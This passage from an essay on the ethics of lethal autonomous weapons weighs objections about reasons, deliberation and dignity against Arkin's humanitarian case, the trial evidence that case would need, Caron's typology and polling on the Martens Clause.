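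One reply is that the commander's reasons are the ones that matter. A bullet has no reasons, and nobody objects to it on that ground. If a commander sends a drone to destroy the guns that are shelling a town, the reason for the attack is to save the town. This reply works well for a weapon that carries out a fixed response, but less well for a planner, because the commander's reason covers the goal and may not cover the means. If the planner selects an ammunition lorry in a market because hitting it is the easiest way to stop the guns, nobody had a reason for choosing the market.

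The other reply is that outcomes matter more. A family killed by a frightened soldier is no better off because he was capable of acting for good reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser largely accept this. They think the lack of right reasons always counts seriously against using the machines but can be outweighed, for example if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes. Their argument therefore cannot support an absolute ban, and is best treated as a reason to prefer people when the two perform about equally well.

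### What happens to people who stop deciding

The third objection concerns the people who use the weapon. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who inflict violence as well as those who suffer it. It argues that these weapons would also strengthen authorisation, which lets people treat an act as settled because a superior approved it, and routinisation, which turns killing into a procedure. Together, the three processes wear away moral restraint.

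UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that Heyns told the Human Rights Council that "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter". Heyns points out that after the two world wars, the leaders who had personally taken the central military decisions founded the United Nations to prevent another. He fears that people who no longer bear the burden of killing will lose that motive. The example is suggestive but weak, because nuclear deterrence, among other things, could also explain why there has been no third world war.

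The reply is that people may deliberate better earlier and at a higher level of command. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether a car is a threat, while a staff of lawyers and officers can spend two weeks deciding which objects a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and can consult people who know the district. It may even be unfair to leave the hardest choices to a frightened 19-year-old soldier.

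Early deliberation has a limit, however, because it concerns classes of people and cannot respond to the individual. The philosopher Michael Walzer describes a soldier who has an enemy in his sights and sees him bathing or smoking a cigarette. Killing him is lawful, but many soldiers have found they could not do it. Staff who approved attacks on "enemy soldiers in this sector" will never have that hesitation. Heyns raises a similar concern when he warns that machines built to meet the legal minimum cannot rise above it, as people sometimes do.

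No one knows how often such mercy occurs or how much autonomy itself erodes restraint. The accounts of Lavender suggest that deliberation can collapse even when a person approves every target. If so, the pressure to approve many targets quickly may be more to blame than the machine's freedom to choose. An inspector can at least check whether the promised deliberation took place. The staff should be able to produce the options they rejected and show what they changed after the last mistake. If each approval merely copies the one before, the reply fails because the staff did not deliberate.

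### The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could fight more humanely than people. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that would check each planned action against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders, and block any action they prohibit.

Machines do not panic, get tired, seek revenge or feel angry about a friend's recent death. According to the United Nations report, a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant may fire at once out of an instinct to survive. A robot could move closer and return fire only if attacked, so it "can shoot second". It could also sacrifice itself where nobody would ask a soldier to.

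Machines also protect the soldiers they replace. Despite the objection described above, Strawser has argued for a duty to use uncrewed aircraft, on the principle that a commander should not expose a subordinate to lethal risk unless doing so achieves something that safer means could not. Supporters of autonomous weapons apply the same principle to them.

Better sensors and guidance may make attacks more precise, as US delegations have argued at the CCW. According to Watts's summary of their statements, autonomy could reduce the risk of civilian harm and help "effectuate" a commander's intent, and states should not stigmatise it. For example, a shell aimed at a tank may hit the house beside it, while a munition that recognises the tank and steers towards it hits the target the commander intended.

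Finally, there may be a duty to use the weapon that complies better with the law. The rule of precaution already gives some support to this view. Some human rights groups have said that forces with "smart" bombs should use them rather than less discriminating ones, and Heyns reports the argument that the same would apply to robots that comply with the law better than people do. UNIDIR notes that the international discussion has included both this claimed duty and the objection to delegating the decision to a machine.

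Asaro has a good answer to much of this. A remote-controlled robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one, so it too can wait to be fired on before shooting, and it also keeps soldiers out of danger. If software is better than people at recognising civilians, an army can use it to advise soldiers. On this view, the advantages come from keeping soldiers safe and better informed, and neither requires letting a machine decide whether to kill.

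The answer is incomplete in two respects. First, a remote-controlled robot needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and some attacks come too fast for anyone to approve each response. Second, the software's advice can fail to help. Suppose software assesses 1,000 people and wrongly classes 20 civilians as lawful targets. An officer with full authority catches 12 of these errors but, through fear or anger, orders attacks on 15 civilians whom the software had cleared. With the 8 errors the officer missed, that makes 23 wrongful attacks, compared with 20 if the software had acted alone. If the officer and the software both had to agree before anyone fired, only those 8 would remain. Requiring agreement would satisfy Asaro's demand for a human decision and keep most of the benefit Arkin hopes for, but more lawful targets would escape, which an army may accept on patrol but not under attack.

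### The evidence the humanitarian case needs

This argument for autonomous weapons is a prediction about performance, so its supporters would have to test at least four arrangements in similar conditions: soldiers at the scene, remote operators, remote operators with software advice, and the autonomous weapon. If they compared the weapon only with frightened soldiers, they would credit autonomy with benefits that come from being far from the fighting.

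The trials would need to include people who surrender, wounded soldiers, armed civilians who are not fighting, and an enemy who tries to fool the sensors. They would also have to be large. Suppose remote operators wrongly attack civilians in 2 per cent of engagements and the weapon does so in 1 per cent. Testers would need about 2,300 engagements by the operators and another 2,300 by the weapon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Someone outside the force and the manufacturer should decide which attacks were wrongful.

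Even a clear win for machines in these trials would not settle whether they should be allowed to choose to kill. Sharkey reports Guglielmo Tamburrini's distinction between narrow consequences, such as deaths in an attack, and wide ones, such as the effect on decisions to go to war. Protecting soldiers is one of the main benefits in the narrow comparison, but a government that expects few of its soldiers to die may start wars more readily. Swarms might also threaten another state's nuclear forces and tempt one side to strike first.

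No published comparison appears to meet these conditions. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that supporters often rely on an abstract and idealised picture of the weapons, which is a fair criticism as long as the trials are missing. The argument for a duty is still sound in form. If good evidence showed that an autonomous weapon saved many civilian lives that no supervised alternative could save, opponents would have to explain why those people should die so that a human could make the decision.

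### Caron's typology and the scope of each argument

Caron (2020), in *Defining semi-autonomous, automated and autonomous weapon systems*, tries to connect the ethics of using a weapon to the kind of machine it is. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as the Reaper drone, can fly themselves but fire only when a person acts. Automated weapons, such as Israel's Iron Dome rocket-defence system, fire by themselves according to a program. Autonomous weapons would exercise moral judgement about when and against whom to use force. Caron holds that none exist, and that a robot programmed with human moral patterns would still only be following its program.

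Caron concludes that whether a weapon is permissible depends on how well it discriminates, how people program and use it, and whom it targets, not on whether a human is in the loop. A landmine and Iron Dome both act without a person, but the mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, while Iron Dome fires only at projectiles that threaten people or infrastructure. Caron credits it with intercepting over a thousand rockets without destroying an airliner. Caron also cites a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed in on the sound of propellers. By Caron's account, two of the three submarines equipped with it sank when their own torpedoes circled back.

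These comparisons show convincingly that automated weapons differ enormously. But Caron's examples make air defence look better than it is, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 show. The typology also groups together weapons that are too different. A Phalanx gun, a munition with a trained recogniser and a drone that composes its own plan of attack would all be "automated", although only the Phalanx uses targeting criteria written by people. Because the autonomous class may stay empty forever, the typology cannot be used to identify which existing weapons need more caution.

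The arguments about delegating the choice to kill are easier to tell apart if one asks whether the weapon responds in fixed ways, chooses its own means, or keeps learning while in use.

| Argument | Fixed responses | Chooses its own means | Learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity: nobody decided on this death | Applies if the weapon can kill people | Applies equally | Applies, and nobody may have approved the current criteria either |
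| Judgement cannot be reduced to rules | Applies if a rule stands in for a legal judgement at the time of attack | Applies most, because the machine weighs harm against advantage | Written rules matter less, but testing is harder |
| The machine lacks the right reasons | Weak, because it carries out a person's choice | Applies | Applies if what it learns affects whom it attacks |
| People stop deliberating | Can apply | Can apply, and people may not foresee the means | Worst if updates need no approval |
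| No fear or revenge | Applies | Applies | Applies, unless it learns from people who act on them |
| Soldiers stay out of danger | Applies to any uncrewed weapon | Applies, and planning may help if the link fails | Learning adds nothing by itself |
| Duty to use the weapon that harms fewest civilians | Applies if trials support it | Applies if trials cover the means it may choose | Hard to establish, because the tested version keeps changing |

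Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept an odd consequence of the argument in the row on right reasons. A mine that could recognise and spare children would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They add that its better discrimination could outweigh this objection, and it surely would for anyone who has to cross the minefield.

Each objection also applies to some systems that do not learn, though learning makes most of the objections harder to answer. Anyone who rejects all killing without a specific human decision also has to reject many simple weapons. If the objection is only to machines that weigh lives, a person can accept the Phalanx but reject the planner.

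### Public opinion and the Martens Clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to the Martens Clause, which first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899. It states that where no specific rule applies, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Opponents argue that if the public finds killing by machine abhorrent, such weapons may be unlawful even without a new treaty.

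Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the Martens Clause has on its own. Heyns calls it a binding rule, while others treat it mainly as a guide to interpreting existing law. The International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find a complete ban on them, despite widespread public horror.

In the best-known poll, Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries in late 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found that 62 per cent opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21 per cent were in favour. The question described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and contrasted them with drones whose targets people choose. Ipsos used online panels, which in some countries over-represent educated city dwellers, but the wording probably matters far more than the sample. The description would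 cover the Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles, though few respondents are likely to have had such a weapon in mind.

In experiments that Horowitz published in 2016, American respondents were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect US troops. Opposition to these weapons in the abstract is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would accept in a war.

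The scenario a survey describes can sway answers in either direction. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which draws on evidence from the United States, Japan and Germany, recounts Sparrow's case of an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Opening a survey with that case would invite outrage, while a robot shielding a convoy would invite approval. Questions about blame also differ from questions about permission, since someone may want a commander punished for a machine's error and still want the army to keep the machine.

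Open letters are weaker evidence of opinion than polls. Sharkey notes that nearly 4,000 researchers in AI and robotics, and over 22,000 other people, signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatures show that many informed people felt strongly, but not what share of the profession agreed, because the letter gave those who disagreed no way to record their view.

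Officers know what fear and exhaustion do to judgement, so their opinions would be valuable. Asaro reports meeting many officers who would support a ban, but the officers one advocate meets are not a representative sample. A useful survey would draw officers at random from several forces, guarantee anonymity, and separate those who have operated automated weapons from those who have not. It should also ask about specific tasks, such as stopping a missile or hunting for individuals, because officers understand the word "autonomous" differently. Even then, it would measure professional judgement, not the public conscience.

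"Conscience" also suggests a more settled view than a first answer to an unfamiliar question. A better survey would ask the same people about a ship's gun, a radar-hunting munition and a drone that searches for individuals, vary the wording, and ask again after they had heard the best arguments on both sides. It would include countries where people are more likely to be targets of these weapons than to own them. If opposition to the drone persisted under all these conditions, it would be substantial evidence about the public conscience, and states would find it harder to claim that the Martens Clause has no bearing on such weapons.
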